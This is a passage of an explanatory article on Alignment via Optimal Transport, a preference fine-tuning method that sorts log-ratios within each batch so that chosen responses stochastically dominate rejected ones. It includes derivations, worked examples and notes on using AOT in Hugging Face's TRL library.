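# Fine-tuning language models so that the rewards of chosen responses stochastically dominate those of rejected ones

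## What does it mean for chosen responses to dominate rejected ones?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers take a model that can already follow instructions and train it to favour responses that a judge has marked as better over those marked as worse. Most methods compare the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt. A smaller family of methods assigns a number to every response and compares the whole distribution of chosen values with that of rejected values. Training then aims to make the chosen values higher than the rejected values at every percentile. Statisticians and economists call this relation first-order stochastic dominance.

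The main example is Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT), which Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues introduced in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024). Optimal transport is the mathematics of matching one distribution to another as efficiently as possible, and here it leads to a loss that can be computed by sorting each batch of data. The nine researchers, from IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, released the paper in June 2024 and published it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. In a talk there, *Industrial Applications of Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, Mroueh reported that AOT had become part of Hugging Face's training library, TRL, and that industrial teams were using the algorithm.

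### Preference data and the two models

An entry in a paired preference dataset has three parts: a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_+$ and a rejected response $y_-$. In the classic method, human labellers choose between two responses sampled from the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Lambert, reports that most popular datasets are now synthetic, with a strong language model as the judge. UltraFeedback, the dataset used in the main AOT experiments, was an early example. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took the chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. So "chosen" can mean that a person or a language model picked the response, or only that it came from the stronger of two models.

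Unpaired data consist of one pool of good prompt-response pairs and another of bad ones, and a prompt does not have to appear in both.

Two models take part in training. The policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the language model whose parameters $\theta$ change. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy from which training starts. Each assigns a probability to any response $y$ given a prompt $x$, by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens (words or pieces of words). These products are minute, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The quantity that matters most below is the log-ratio:

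$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose a response has log-probability −200 under the reference policy and −195 under the policy. Its log-ratio is 5, so the policy produces it about 148 times as often as the reference does.

### Where the log-ratio reward comes from

The use of the log-ratio as a reward goes back to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They started from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first fit a separate reward model $r(x,y)$ to preference data and then look for the policy that maximises

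$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The KL divergence in the second term is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses, and it grows as the policy drifts from the reference. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of that drift.

This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Moving the reward inside the logarithm puts $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ in the denominator. That expression is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum,

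$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

makes it one. The objective is now a KL divergence between the policy and this new distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

$$\pi^{\star}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

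Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\,\log Z(x) + \log \pi^{\star}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, then, the reward is the log-ratio of the policy that is optimal for it, times $\beta$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by using the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. In that model the probability that a judge prefers one response to another is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\log Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. Maximising the likelihood of the observed preferences then means minimising the DPO loss:

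$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_+,y_-)} \log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)} \right)$$

The loss falls as the log-ratio of the chosen response increases relative to that of the rejected one, and pairs in the wrong order get the most weight in the gradient. The missing $\log Z(x)$ doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues proved that two rewards differing only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. The term does not cancel when comparing responses to different prompts, which complicates the unpaired case.

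AOT uses this reward too, but Melnyk and colleagues drop the factor $\beta$ and the prompt term from their definitions and work with the bare log-ratio. This number comes from the model under training and measures how far training has shifted the probability of a response from where it started. It is not a human rating or the score of a separate reward model. A response can have a high log-ratio and still be improbable. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that both responses may lose probability while their ratio moves in the preferred direction, so a higher log-ratio for the chosen response does not mean that it has become more likely. For example, if the log-ratios are −10 for the chosen response and −30 for the rejected one, the chosen response leads by 20 but has become about 22,000 times less likely than it was at the start.

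Present evidence suggests that log-ratios do not track a judge's preferences on new material very well. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, the log-ratio of a DPO-trained model, Tülu 3 8B, was higher for the preferred response in 55.4% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a separate reward model of similar size, scored the preferred response higher in 70.0%. The two models had different training data, so the gap could have several causes. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) held the data, the loss and the underlying language model fixed and changed only how the reward is computed. The log-ratio still tended to generalise worse, especially on data unlike the training set. Dominance in log-ratios therefore describes how training has changed the probabilities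 of responses and is only loosely related to their quality.

### Quantiles and first-order dominance

The quantile of a distribution at level $p$ is the value below which a share $p$ of the distribution lies. Formally, if $F_Z(\eta)$ is the probability that a random quantity $Z$ is at most $\eta$, then

$$Q_Z(p) = \inf\{\eta : F_Z(\eta) \ge p\}.$$

The quantile at 0.5 is the median, and the quantile at 0.05 marks off the worst twentieth. One quantity dominates another in the first order if none of its quantiles is lower:

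$$Z_1 \succcurlyeq Z_2 \iff Q_{Z_1}(p) \ge Q_{Z_2}(p) \text{ for all } p \in [0,1].$$

One list dominates another of equal length if, when both are sorted from lowest to highest, each value in the first is at least as large as the value at the same position in the second.

Chosen responses can have a higher mean log-ratio than rejected ones without dominating them. For example, four chosen responses might have log-ratios of −6, 2, 4 and 12, and four rejected responses −2, 0, 1 and 5. The chosen mean is 3 and the rejected mean is 1. When the two lists are compared in order from lowest to highest, the chosen value is higher in three of the four pairs. The chosen responses still do not dominate, because their lowest value, −6, is below the lowest rejected value, −2. They would dominate if the −6 were −1.

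An economic interpretation of dominance explains why the bottom of the list matters so much. One distribution dominates another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high for every increasing utility function (flat stretches are allowed). Müller and Wiesel (2026), in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport*, trace this interpretation to work by Hadar and Russell in 1969. It means that anyone who prefers more to less will favour the dominating side, whatever their attitude to risk. In the example above, a person who cares only about avoiding values below −4 might assign utility 1 to everything above −4 and 0 to everything below. For this person, the rejected list has expected utility 1 and the chosen list has 0.75, so neither list dominates, even though the chosen list has the higher mean. Once −6 becomes −1, no increasing utility function favours the rejected list.

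Dominance requires all such utility functions to agree, so for many pairs of distributions neither dominates. Müller and Wiesel give the example of a random payoff compared with a fixed benchmark. If the payoff has any chance of falling below the benchmark, it cannot dominate, however large its average. One normal distribution can dominate another only if the two have the same spread, because otherwise the wider one has more probability far out in both tails. Moving the means further apart pushes the violation further into the tail but never removes it. There is no reason to expect real log-ratios to have equal spreads, so a practical method has to penalise the size or extent of violations rather than require that there be none.

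### From pairs to distributions

Behind the DPO loss, Melnyk and colleagues see a stricter condition, which the logistic function softens into something trainable. This is the pairwise requirement. For every prompt and its two responses,

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} \;\ge\; \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}.$$

Moving the terms around gives an equivalent inequality in which each side involves only one model:

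$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)} \;\ge\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}.$$

Each side is now a margin, the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under a single model. The inequality now requires that training not shrink the margin on any pair. It is equivalent to the first inequality. Melnyk and colleagues derive the two versions of AOT, one from each inequality, by requiring stochastic dominance instead of requiring the inequality to hold for every pair.

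**Unpaired requirement (Definition 1).** Let $(X_+, Y_+)$ be a random prompt and response from the chosen pool and $(X_-, Y_-)$ a random prompt and response from the rejected pool. The policy satisfies the requirement if

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(Y_+ \mid X_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y_+ \mid X_+)} \;\succcurlyeq\; \log \frac{\pi_\theta(Y_- \mid X_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y_- \mid X_-)}.$$

The distribution of chosen log-ratios must dominate that of rejected log-ratios. Both depend on the policy, so both distributions change during training. An optimiser can create a gap between them by raising the chosen values, lowering the rejected ones, or lowering both, but the rejected ones more.

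**Paired requirement (Definition 2).** Let $(X, Y_+, Y_-)$ be a random entry from a paired dataset. The policy satisfies the requirement if

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(Y_+ \mid X)}{\pi_\theta(Y_- \mid X)} \;\succcurlyeq\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y_+ \mid X)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y_- \mid X)}.$$

Here the policy's margins must dominate the reference policy's margins. The reference margins depend only on the data and the frozen reference model, so they stay fixed while training changes the policy's margins.

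Only the paired version needs both a chosen and a rejected response for each prompt, as Mroueh (2024) stressed in lecture slides that share the paper's title. The unpaired version can still use paired data by ignoring which chosen response goes with which rejected one, and Melnyk and colleagues trained it that way on UltraFeedback.

An untrained policy already satisfies these definitions. At the first step the policy equals the reference, so every log-ratio is zero and the two sides of each requirement have identical distributions, which is enough for weak dominance. To improve the policy, the loss must therefore encourage a gap between the two distributions even after weak dominance holds.

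### Why the pairwise requirement is stronger

A policy that meets the pairwise requirement on every pair also meets both distributional requirements on the same data. For log-ratios, each rejected response above a given threshold has a chosen partner at least as high, so at least as many chosen responses as rejected ones lie above the threshold. This holds for every threshold, so the chosen log-ratios stochastically dominate the rejected ones. The same argument applies to margins, with the policy's margin on each pair in place of the chosen log-ratio and the reference margin in place of the rejected one.

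The converse fails because dominance does not depend on which chosen response is paired with which rejected one. By a theorem of Volker Strassen, one distribution dominates another if and only if there is *some* way of matching their values so that the dominating side is never lower. The pairs in a dataset are one way of matching them. Sorting both sets of values gives another, and for real numbers it is the only one that needs checking, since *A monotone isomorphism theorem* (2015) includes the result that matching quantile to quantile works exactly when dominance holds. But sorting can match the chosen response for one prompt with the rejected response for a different prompt.

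The example below shows the difference with two prompts and invented values. Each policy margin equals the reference margin plus the chosen log-ratio minus the rejected log-ratio.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-ratio | 1 | 5 | 1, 5 |
| Rejected log-ratio | 3 | 0 | 0, 3 |
| Policy margin | 2 | 5 | 2, 5 |
| Reference margin | 4 | 0 | 0, 4 |

On prompt A, training has raised the log-probability of the rejected response more than that of the chosen one, shrinking the margin from 4 to 2. Yet when the values are sorted and compared rank by rank, the chosen log-ratios (1 and 5) exceed the rejected ones (0 and 3), and the policy margins (2 and 5) exceed the reference margins (0 and 4). Both distributional requirements therefore hold, even though the pairwise requirement fails on half the prompts.

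In larger datasets, the chosen responses can dominate even when the policy misorders a larger share of the pairs. Suppose 100 prompts are numbered from 1 to 100, and the chosen log-ratio for each prompt equals its number. Each rejected log-ratio is 0.5 higher than its chosen partner, except on prompt 100, where it is 0.5. When sorted, the chosen values are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and the rejected values are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 99.5. The chosen values are therefore higher at every quantile, even though the policy has the order wrong on 99 of the 100 prompts. Training is unlikely to produce this arrangement, but the definition allows it.

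The two distributional requirements can disagree, even though both come from the same inequality. Swapping the reference margins in the table, so that prompt A has 0 and prompt B has 4, changes the policy margins to −2 and 9. The unpaired requirement still holds because the log-ratios have not changed, but the paired one fails because the lowest policy margin, −2, is below the lowest reference margin, 0. The reverse can also happen, because shifting both log-ratios for a prompt by the same amount leaves its margin unchanged but can affect the unpaired requirement. If both log-ratios for prompt A in the original table are lowered by 6, the paired requirement still holds. The chosen log-ratios become −5 and 5, while the rejected ones become −3 and 0, and the unpaired requirement fails because −5 is below −3.

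### The gap that AOT was meant to fill

If every chosen response has a higher reward than the rejected response it is paired with, the chosen rewards dominate the rejected ones. Melnyk and colleagues argued that earlier methods for paired data improve the reward of chosen responses sample by sample, and that this does not produce a preference between the two distributions. That is wrong as a claim about what dominance requires, but more plausible as a claim about trained models. DPO minimises an average loss and leaves some pairs in the wrong order, and these pairs may be concentrated at one end of the distribution, where they break dominance. How much a distributional loss can add depends on how often this happens, which has to be tested by experiment. When each prompt comes with its own chosen and rejected response, a method that compares only distributions also discards the information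 about which two belong together.

Their case is easier to accept for unpaired data, which has no pairing information to discard and which DPO cannot use. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2024, already handled separate pools of good and bad responses. Melnyk and colleagues describe KTO as pushing each chosen reward above the average rejected reward and each rejected reward below the average chosen one. AOT instead compares the chosen and rejected rewards at every quantile.

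## How does sorting turn dominance into a training loss?

Dominance is a yes-or-no condition that must hold at every percentile, but gradient descent needs a single number that changes smoothly with the policy's parameters and falls as the condition comes closer to holding. Melnyk and colleagues construct this number as an integral over percentiles, which they rewrite as a matching problem that sorting can solve.

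The derivation is the same for both versions of AOT. Let $U$ and $V$ be quantities such that $U$ should dominate $V$. In the unpaired version, $U$ is the log-ratio for chosen responses and $V$ is the log-ratio for rejected ones. In the paired version, $U$ is the policy's margin and $V$ is the reference policy's margin.

### From every percentile to one number

Wherever dominance fails, the difference between the two quantiles, $Q_U(p) - Q_V(p)$, is negative. Melnyk and colleagues apply a violation penalty $h$ to this difference and average the result over all levels:

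$$\varepsilon(\theta) = \int_0^1 h\big(Q_{U_\theta}(p) - Q_{V_\theta}(p)\big)\, dp$$

The simplest penalty is 1 for a negative difference and 0 otherwise. The integral is then the share of percentiles at which dominance fails. In the earlier example, with chosen log-ratios of −6, 2, 4 and 12 and rejected ones of −2, 0, 1 and 5, the integral is 0.25 because the chosen log-ratio is smaller than the rejected one only at the lowest of the four ranks.

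That share is of no use for training. If the −6 rises to −3, the policy has improved, but the share is still 0.25. Small changes in the parameters almost always leave it where it was, so its gradient is zero. Classification has the same problem with counting errors, and the usual remedy there is to replace the count with a convex function. Melnyk and colleagues do the same. Their algorithms use the logistic penalty

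$$h(x) = \log\big(1 + e^{-\beta x}\big),$$

which is large when $x$ is well below zero and shrinks towards zero as $x$ grows. (Other penalties are possible, and the choice affects which violations training removes first.) The logistic penalty never reaches zero, so the integral stays positive even when $U$ dominates $V$, and training can reduce it further by widening the gap.

### From quantiles to optimal transport

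Minimising the integral directly would mean differentiating through the quantile function. To avoid this, Melnyk and colleagues use a theorem from Filippo Santambrogio's 2015 textbook on optimal transport.

Suppose that every value of $U$ needs a partner among the values of $V$, and that matching $u$ with $v$ costs $h(u - v)$. For two lists of equal length, a matching is simply a way of pairing them off. For general distributions it is a joint distribution $\gamma$ whose two marginals are the distributions of $U$ and $V$, which allows a value to split its weight among several partners. The optimal transport cost is the lowest average cost that any matching can achieve. The theorem applies to every convex $h$ that is never negative:

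$$\int_0^1 h\big(Q_U(p) - Q_V(p)\big)\, dp \;=\; \min_{\gamma} \int h(u - v)\, d\gamma(u,v)$$

Matching each quantile of $U$ with the same quantile of $V$ attains the minimum. This is the only matching that does so if $h$ is strictly convex, as the logistic penalty is.

AOT's logistic cost is low when $u$ is far above $v$ and high when $u$ is far below, so reducing it pushes the chosen values above the rejected ones. This differs from the classic transport problem, where the cost is the distance between $u$ and $v$ and reducing it would pull the two distributions together.

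A training batch contains $n$ values of each kind. Write $u_{(1)} \le \dots \le u_{(n)}$ for the first list in order and $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(n)}$ for the second. The quantile function of a list is a staircase with $n$ steps of width $1/n$, and the height of the $i$-th step is the $i$-th smallest value. The integral therefore becomes an average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h\big(u_{(i)} - v_{(i)}\big)$$

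This is the AOT loss. The formula follows from putting the two staircases into the integral, so it does not need the transport theorem. The theorem shows that no other way of pairing the two lists would give a lower loss. It also makes soft sorting and the dual form described below possible.

### Why sorted matching is cheapest

Two values on each side, $u_1 \le u_2$ and $v_1 \le v_2$, are enough to show why. Matching them in order gives the differences $u_1 - v_1$ and $u_2 - v_2$. Matching them in the opposite order gives $u_1 - v_2$ and $u_2 - v_1$. Both pairs of differences have the same sum, but the second pair is at least as far apart, since $u_1 - v_2$ is the lowest of the four differences and $u_2 - v_1$ is the highest.

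Each in-order difference lies between the two crossed ones, so for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$u_1 - v_1 = \lambda(u_1 - v_2) + (1-\lambda)(u_2 - v_1), \qquad u_2 - v_2 = (1-\lambda)(u_1 - v_2) + \lambda(u_2 - v_1).$$

A convex function of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the function. Applying this to both equations and adding the results makes $\lambda$ drop out:

$$h(u_1 - v_1) + h(u_2 - v_2) \;\le\; h(u_1 - v_2) + h(u_2 - v_1).$$

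Swapping two crossed partners therefore never raises the cost. In longer lists, any out-of-order matching contains a crossed pair, and a finite number of these swaps leads to the sorted matching. Splitting values among several partners can't lower the cost further, because every split matching of two lists of equal length is a weighted average of one-to-one matchings.

The argument fails without convexity. Suppose that the chosen values are 0 and 2, the rejected values are 1 and 3, and the penalty counts negative differences. The sorted matching has two violations, −1 and −1. The crossed matching has only one, because its differences are −3 and 1. The matching with the lowest penalty would therefore understate the share of percentiles at which dominance fails.

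### One batch, worked by hand

For example, a batch of three pairs might have chosen log-ratios of 6, 1 and 4 and rejected log-ratios of 2, 3 and −1. The policy has the second pair in the wrong order, since 1 is below 3. Sorting gives 1, 4, 6 for the chosen responses and −1, 2, 3 for the rejected ones. The differences between the sorted values are 2, 2 and 3, which are all positive, so the chosen responses dominate.

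Three chosen values and three rejected values allow six matchings. The table gives the mean logistic loss of each one with $\beta = 1$.

| Rejected partners of 1, 4 and 6 | Differences | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 2, 3 (sorted) | 2, 2, 3 | 0.101 |
| −1, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 4 | 0.153 |
| 2, −1, 3 | −1, 5, 3 | 0.456 |
| 2, 3, −1 | −1, 1, 7 | 0.542 |
| 3, −1, 2 (original pairs) | −2, 5, 4 | 0.717 |
| 3, 2, −1 | −2, 2, 7 | 0.752 |

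The differences add up to 7 in every row, so only their spread affects the loss. Two swaps turn the original pairs into the sorted matching. Swapping the rejected values paired with the chosen values 1 and 4 lowers the loss from 0.717 to 0.153, and then swapping those paired with 4 and 6 lowers it to 0.101.

The loss on the original pairs is the DPO loss for this batch. Almost all of it comes from the second pair, which contributes 2.127 of the total 2.152. Sorting matches that pair's chosen response with the rejected response from the third pair, and its rejected response with the chosen response from the first, so the misordering no longer shows up in the loss. An untrained policy has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693, under either method, because all its log-ratios are zero. This policy is therefore slightly worse than an untrained one by the DPO loss, but much better by the unpaired AOT loss.

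The paired version also uses the reference margins. Suppose these are 0, 5 and −2. Adding each pair's log-ratio difference (4, −2 and 5) gives policy margins of 4, 3 and 3. Sorted from smallest to largest, the policy margins are 3, 3 and 4, and the reference margins are −2, 0 and 5. Subtracting the sorted reference margins from the sorted policy margins gives 5, 3 and −1. The mean loss is 0.456, and dominance fails because the largest policy margin, 4, is below the largest reference margin, 5.

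### The algorithm

The two versions differ only in the numbers that they sort:

```
Given: policy π, frozen reference policy ref, scale β, batch size b

AOT UNPAIRED
repeat
    draw b chosen examples   (x⁺, y⁺)
    draw b rejected examples (x⁻, y⁻)
    for i = 1 to b
        u[i] = log π(y⁺[i] | x⁺[i]) − log ref(y⁺[i] | x⁺[i])
        v[i] = log π(y⁻[i] | x⁻[i]) − log ref(y⁻[i] | x⁻[i])
    sort u;  sort v
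    loss = average over i of log(1 + exp(−β · (u[i] − v[i])))
    take one gradient step on the loss

AOT PAIRED
repeat
    draw b entries (x, y⁺, y⁻)
    for i = 1 to b
        u[i] = log π(y⁺[i] | x[i])   − log π(y⁻[i] | x[i])
        v[i] = log ref(y⁺[i] | x[i]) − log ref(y⁻[i] | x[i])
    sort u;  sort v
    loss = average over i of log(1 + exp(−β · (u[i] − v[i])))
    take one gradient step on the loss
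```

Without the sorting step, either version becomes DPO on paired data. All three methods require the same log-probabilities for each pair, two from the policy and two from the reference. Sorting a few dozen numbers adds almost nothing to the running time. In the code that Melnyk and colleagues published for TRL, AOT takes a few extra lines inside the existing DPO loss function.

### Gradients through a sort

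Sorting looks like an awkward operation to differentiate, because ranks change in jumps. In practice it causes little trouble. At each step the program sorts the two lists, holds the resulting matching fixed and differentiates the loss as if the partners were permanent:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h'\big(u_{(i)} - v_{(i)}\big)\; \nabla_\theta\big(u_{(i)} - v_{(i)}\big)$$

This gives the exact gradient of the batch loss unless two values in the same list are equal. When all values differ, a small enough change in the parameters doesn't reorder the values. At a tie, the loss is continuous but has a kink. Melnyk and colleagues compare this to ReLU, a common neural network component that has a kink at zero and trains without difficulty.

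Every log-ratio is zero before the first update, so training the unpaired version starts at a tie. The tie is harmless because all the differences are zero too, so every term has the same weight $h'(0)$ and the gradient does not depend on how the sort pairs the responses.

When the matching is held fixed, the gradient reflects how each value should move relative to its current partner, but not how the ranks themselves might change. Melnyk and colleagues therefore also tried soft sorting, which replaces the exact permutation with a smoothed one. Each entry in the sorted list becomes a blend of several values, with most of the weight on those that belong near that rank. The weights vary smoothly with the values, so the gradient also accounts for changes in the ordering. A regularisation setting controls the amount of blending, and the published code fixes it at 0.1.

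The two kinds of sorting scored about the same. Melnyk and colleagues trained the language model Merlinite-7B and tested it on AlpacaEval, where another language model compares responses to 805 questions with reference answers from GPT-4. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the paired version scored 44.3 with soft sorting and 43.8 with hard sorting, while the unpaired version scored 48.4 with soft sorting and 49.2 with hard sorting. Repeated runs of the paired version had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so its half-point gap is well within the noise. On the six other benchmarks, hard and soft sorting differed by at most 0.8 points. The soft-sorting scores match those in the paper's main results table, so the main results apparently come from soft sorting.

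### The dual form

Every optimal transport problem has a second formulation, known as its dual, which replaces the search for a cheap matching with a search for two functions. Let $\varphi$ assign a number to each chosen value and $\psi$ a number to each rejected value, subject to the condition that $\varphi(u) - \psi(v) \le h(u - v)$ for every possible $u$ and $v$. Averaging this inequality over any matching shows that $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(U)] - \mathbb{E}[\psi(V)]$ cannot exceed the cost of that matching. The best choice of functions closes the gap completely, so the highest value of this expression equals the lowest matching cost. Training the policy then means solving

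$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\varphi,\,\psi} \;\; \mathbb{E}[\varphi(U_\theta)] - \mathbb{E}[\psi(V_\theta)].$$

Melnyk and colleagues describe this as a game between the policy and the dual functions. The dual functions are chosen to maximize the measured violation of dominance, and the policy is trained to reduce it. Generative adversarial networks have a similar structure, but their second player is a neural network that must also be trained. AOT needs no second network because sorting a batch of single numbers finds the inner optimum exactly. The dual is useful for theory because its two expectations are plain averages over the data, which makes it easier to bound how far the loss on a sample can differ from the loss on the whole population.

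### AOT in Hugging Face's TRL library

TRL's DPO trainer also supports AOT. Setting `loss_type="aot"` selects the paired version, and `loss_type="aot_unpaired"` selects the unpaired one (Hugging Face, *DPO Trainer* documentation, 2026).

The option names used to be more confusing. An older edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* used `aot_pair` for unpaired data and `aot` for paired data. Hugging Face had renamed `aot_pair` to `aot_unpaired` by a later edition, which predates version 0.29.0. Zare Chavoshi's (2025) *Source code for easydel.trainers.direct_preference_optimization_trainer._fn* still uses the old name in EasyDeL, a separate training library. There, `aot_pair` sorts the log-ratios of chosen and rejected responses, which is the unpaired method. When rerunning an old script, checking which quantities it sorts is safer than relying on the label.

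Even `aot_unpaired` needs a paired dataset, although it ignores the pairing. Hugging Face requires each training example to contain a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. A developer with separate pools of good and bad responses to different prompts would have to adapt the data format or the code.

AOT does not work with some of the trainer's other features. One of these gives each preference pair its own weight, but after sorting, a term in the loss no longer belongs to a single pair. The documented settings do not include soft sorting. The trainer also records no metric that compares quantiles. The closest is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward, which would be two thirds for the batch above, even though dominance holds there. Users who want to know whether training has produced dominance have to sort the log-ratios and check for themselves.

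The default value of $\beta$ is 0.1, ten times the value in the original experiments. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which lists settings for reproducing published methods, gives 0.01 for both versions of AOT. Sorting matters less at the smaller value because the logistic penalty is almost a straight line when $\beta x$ is small, and under a straight line every pairing gives the same loss. With $\beta = 0.01$, the three-pair batch has a loss of 0.6816 after sorting and 0.6817 in the original pairing. At that setting, sorting makes a substantial difference only if the log-ratios in a batch are spread over roughly a hundred units.

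### How many responses to sort at once

Splitting a batch into smaller ones does not change the average DPO loss, because each pair contributes its own term, but it can raise the average AOT loss. With $\beta = 1$, sorting all three pairs above together gives an unpaired AOT loss of 0.101. If only two pairs fit into memory at a time, the average over the three possible batches is 0.304. With one pair at a time there is nothing to sort, and the average is 0.717, the same as for DPO. Smaller batches can never give a lower average, because any matching made within them is also available when sorting the full batch.

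A loss measured on small batches therefore tends to overstate the loss on the full distribution, and its gradient is also biased. Melnyk and colleagues proved that the gradient bias disappears as the batch grows, provided that the distributions are bounded and have densities, and that the gradients are bounded. The result gives no rate of convergence, so it does not show how large the batch needs to be.

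In ordinary training, developers can imitate a large batch by spreading it over several GPUs or by gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several small batches before each update. Neither necessarily enlarges the set that AOT sorts. In the code that Melnyk and colleagues published, the loss function sorts the values passed to it and doesn't gather any from other GPUs or earlier batches. TRL appears to work the same way. Hugging Face describes the inputs to its loss function as the log-probabilities of a single batch. It used to advise AOT users to maximise the batch size per GPU, and now says more mildly that "larger per-GPU batch sizes help". If each GPU sorts its own values, accumulating gradients over four batches of 8 gives four sorted lists of 8 rather than one of 32.

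TRL defaults to 8 examples per device, so the lowest rank in each sorted list represents the bottom eighth of the distribution, which enforces dominance in the tails only coarsely. Sorting across GPUs would add little overhead, since each response contributes only one number. Sorting across gradient accumulation steps is harder, because the program would need the log-ratios from all the small batches before it could assign partners, and would then have to run the model a second time to compute the gradients.

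Melnyk and colleagues tested the effect of batch size by training AOT with different numbers of samples per GPU, up to a limit of 35 set by the memory of their eight H100s. The AlpacaEval score, again with Llama-3-70B as the judge, rose with the batch size. They attribute this to a better approximation of stochastic dominance and cite their theorem on sample complexity. But that theorem concerns the total number of training examples, not the batch size, so the result on gradient bias is more relevant. A larger batch also makes gradients less noisy and reduces the number of updates per pass through the data, which could change the score of any method. Because the experiment did not include DPO runs at the same batch sizes, it does not show that sorting caused the improvement.

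## How should violations of dominance be penalised?

The violation penalty $h$ applies to the difference $x$ between the two sorted values at each rank, and its slope sets how strongly the next gradient step pushes them apart. A rank where the slope is −4 gets four times the weight of a rank where it is −1. A positive slope pulls the values together.

The table compares the penalties that Melnyk and colleagues discuss, with $\beta = 1$ wherever $\beta$ appears. It gives each penalty's value and slope at differences of −2, 0 and 2, in that order.

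| Penalty | $h(x)$ | Values | Slopes | What the average over quantiles measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if $x<0$, else 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, undefined, 0 | Share of quantiles violated |
| Hinge | $\max(0,-x)$ | 2, 0, 0 | −1, kink, 0 | Wasserstein-1 distance to dominance |
| Squared hinge, no gap | $\max(0,-x)^2$ | 4, 0, 0 | −4, 0, 0 | Squared Wasserstein-2 distance to dominance |
| Squared hinge, gap $\beta$ | $\max(0,\beta-x)^2$ | 9, 1, 0 | −6, −2, 0 | Squared Wasserstein-2 distance to dominance by at least $\beta$ |
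| Logistic, scale $\beta$ | $\log(1+e^{-\beta x})$ | 2.127, 0.693, 0.127 | −0.881, −0.5, −0.119 | No distance; a smoothed hinge |
| Least squares | $(\beta-x)^2$ | 9, 1, 1 | −6, −2, 2 | Squared Wasserstein-2 distance to an exact shift by $\beta$ |

### From penalties to distances

A Wasserstein distance measures how far values must move to turn one distribution into another. Wasserstein-1 is the average distance moved, and Wasserstein-2 is the square root of the average squared distance. The smallest change that makes $U$ dominate $V$ raises each quantile of $U$ that falls short to the level of the same quantile of $V$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Any other dominating distribution has to move those quantiles at least as far. The hinge penalty is the average move, and the squared hinge is the average squared move.

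This calculation keeps $V$ fixed, as in paired AOT. In the unpaired version, both distributions move. *An optimal transportation approach for assessing almost stochastic order* (del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán, 2017) derives the distance for that case. The two quantiles meet halfway, which halves the squared distance but doesn't change which policy is best.

The hinge and the squared hinge treat small violations differently. Across four ranks, a single shortfall of 4 and a shortfall of 1 at every rank both have an average hinge penalty of 1, but their average squared hinge penalties are 4 and 1. Melnyk and colleagues compare the hinge to the Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The hinge's slope is the same for small and large violations, so training keeps reducing a violation until it is gone. The squared hinge concentrates on the worst ranks, but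 its slope shrinks with the violation, so many small violations may persist.

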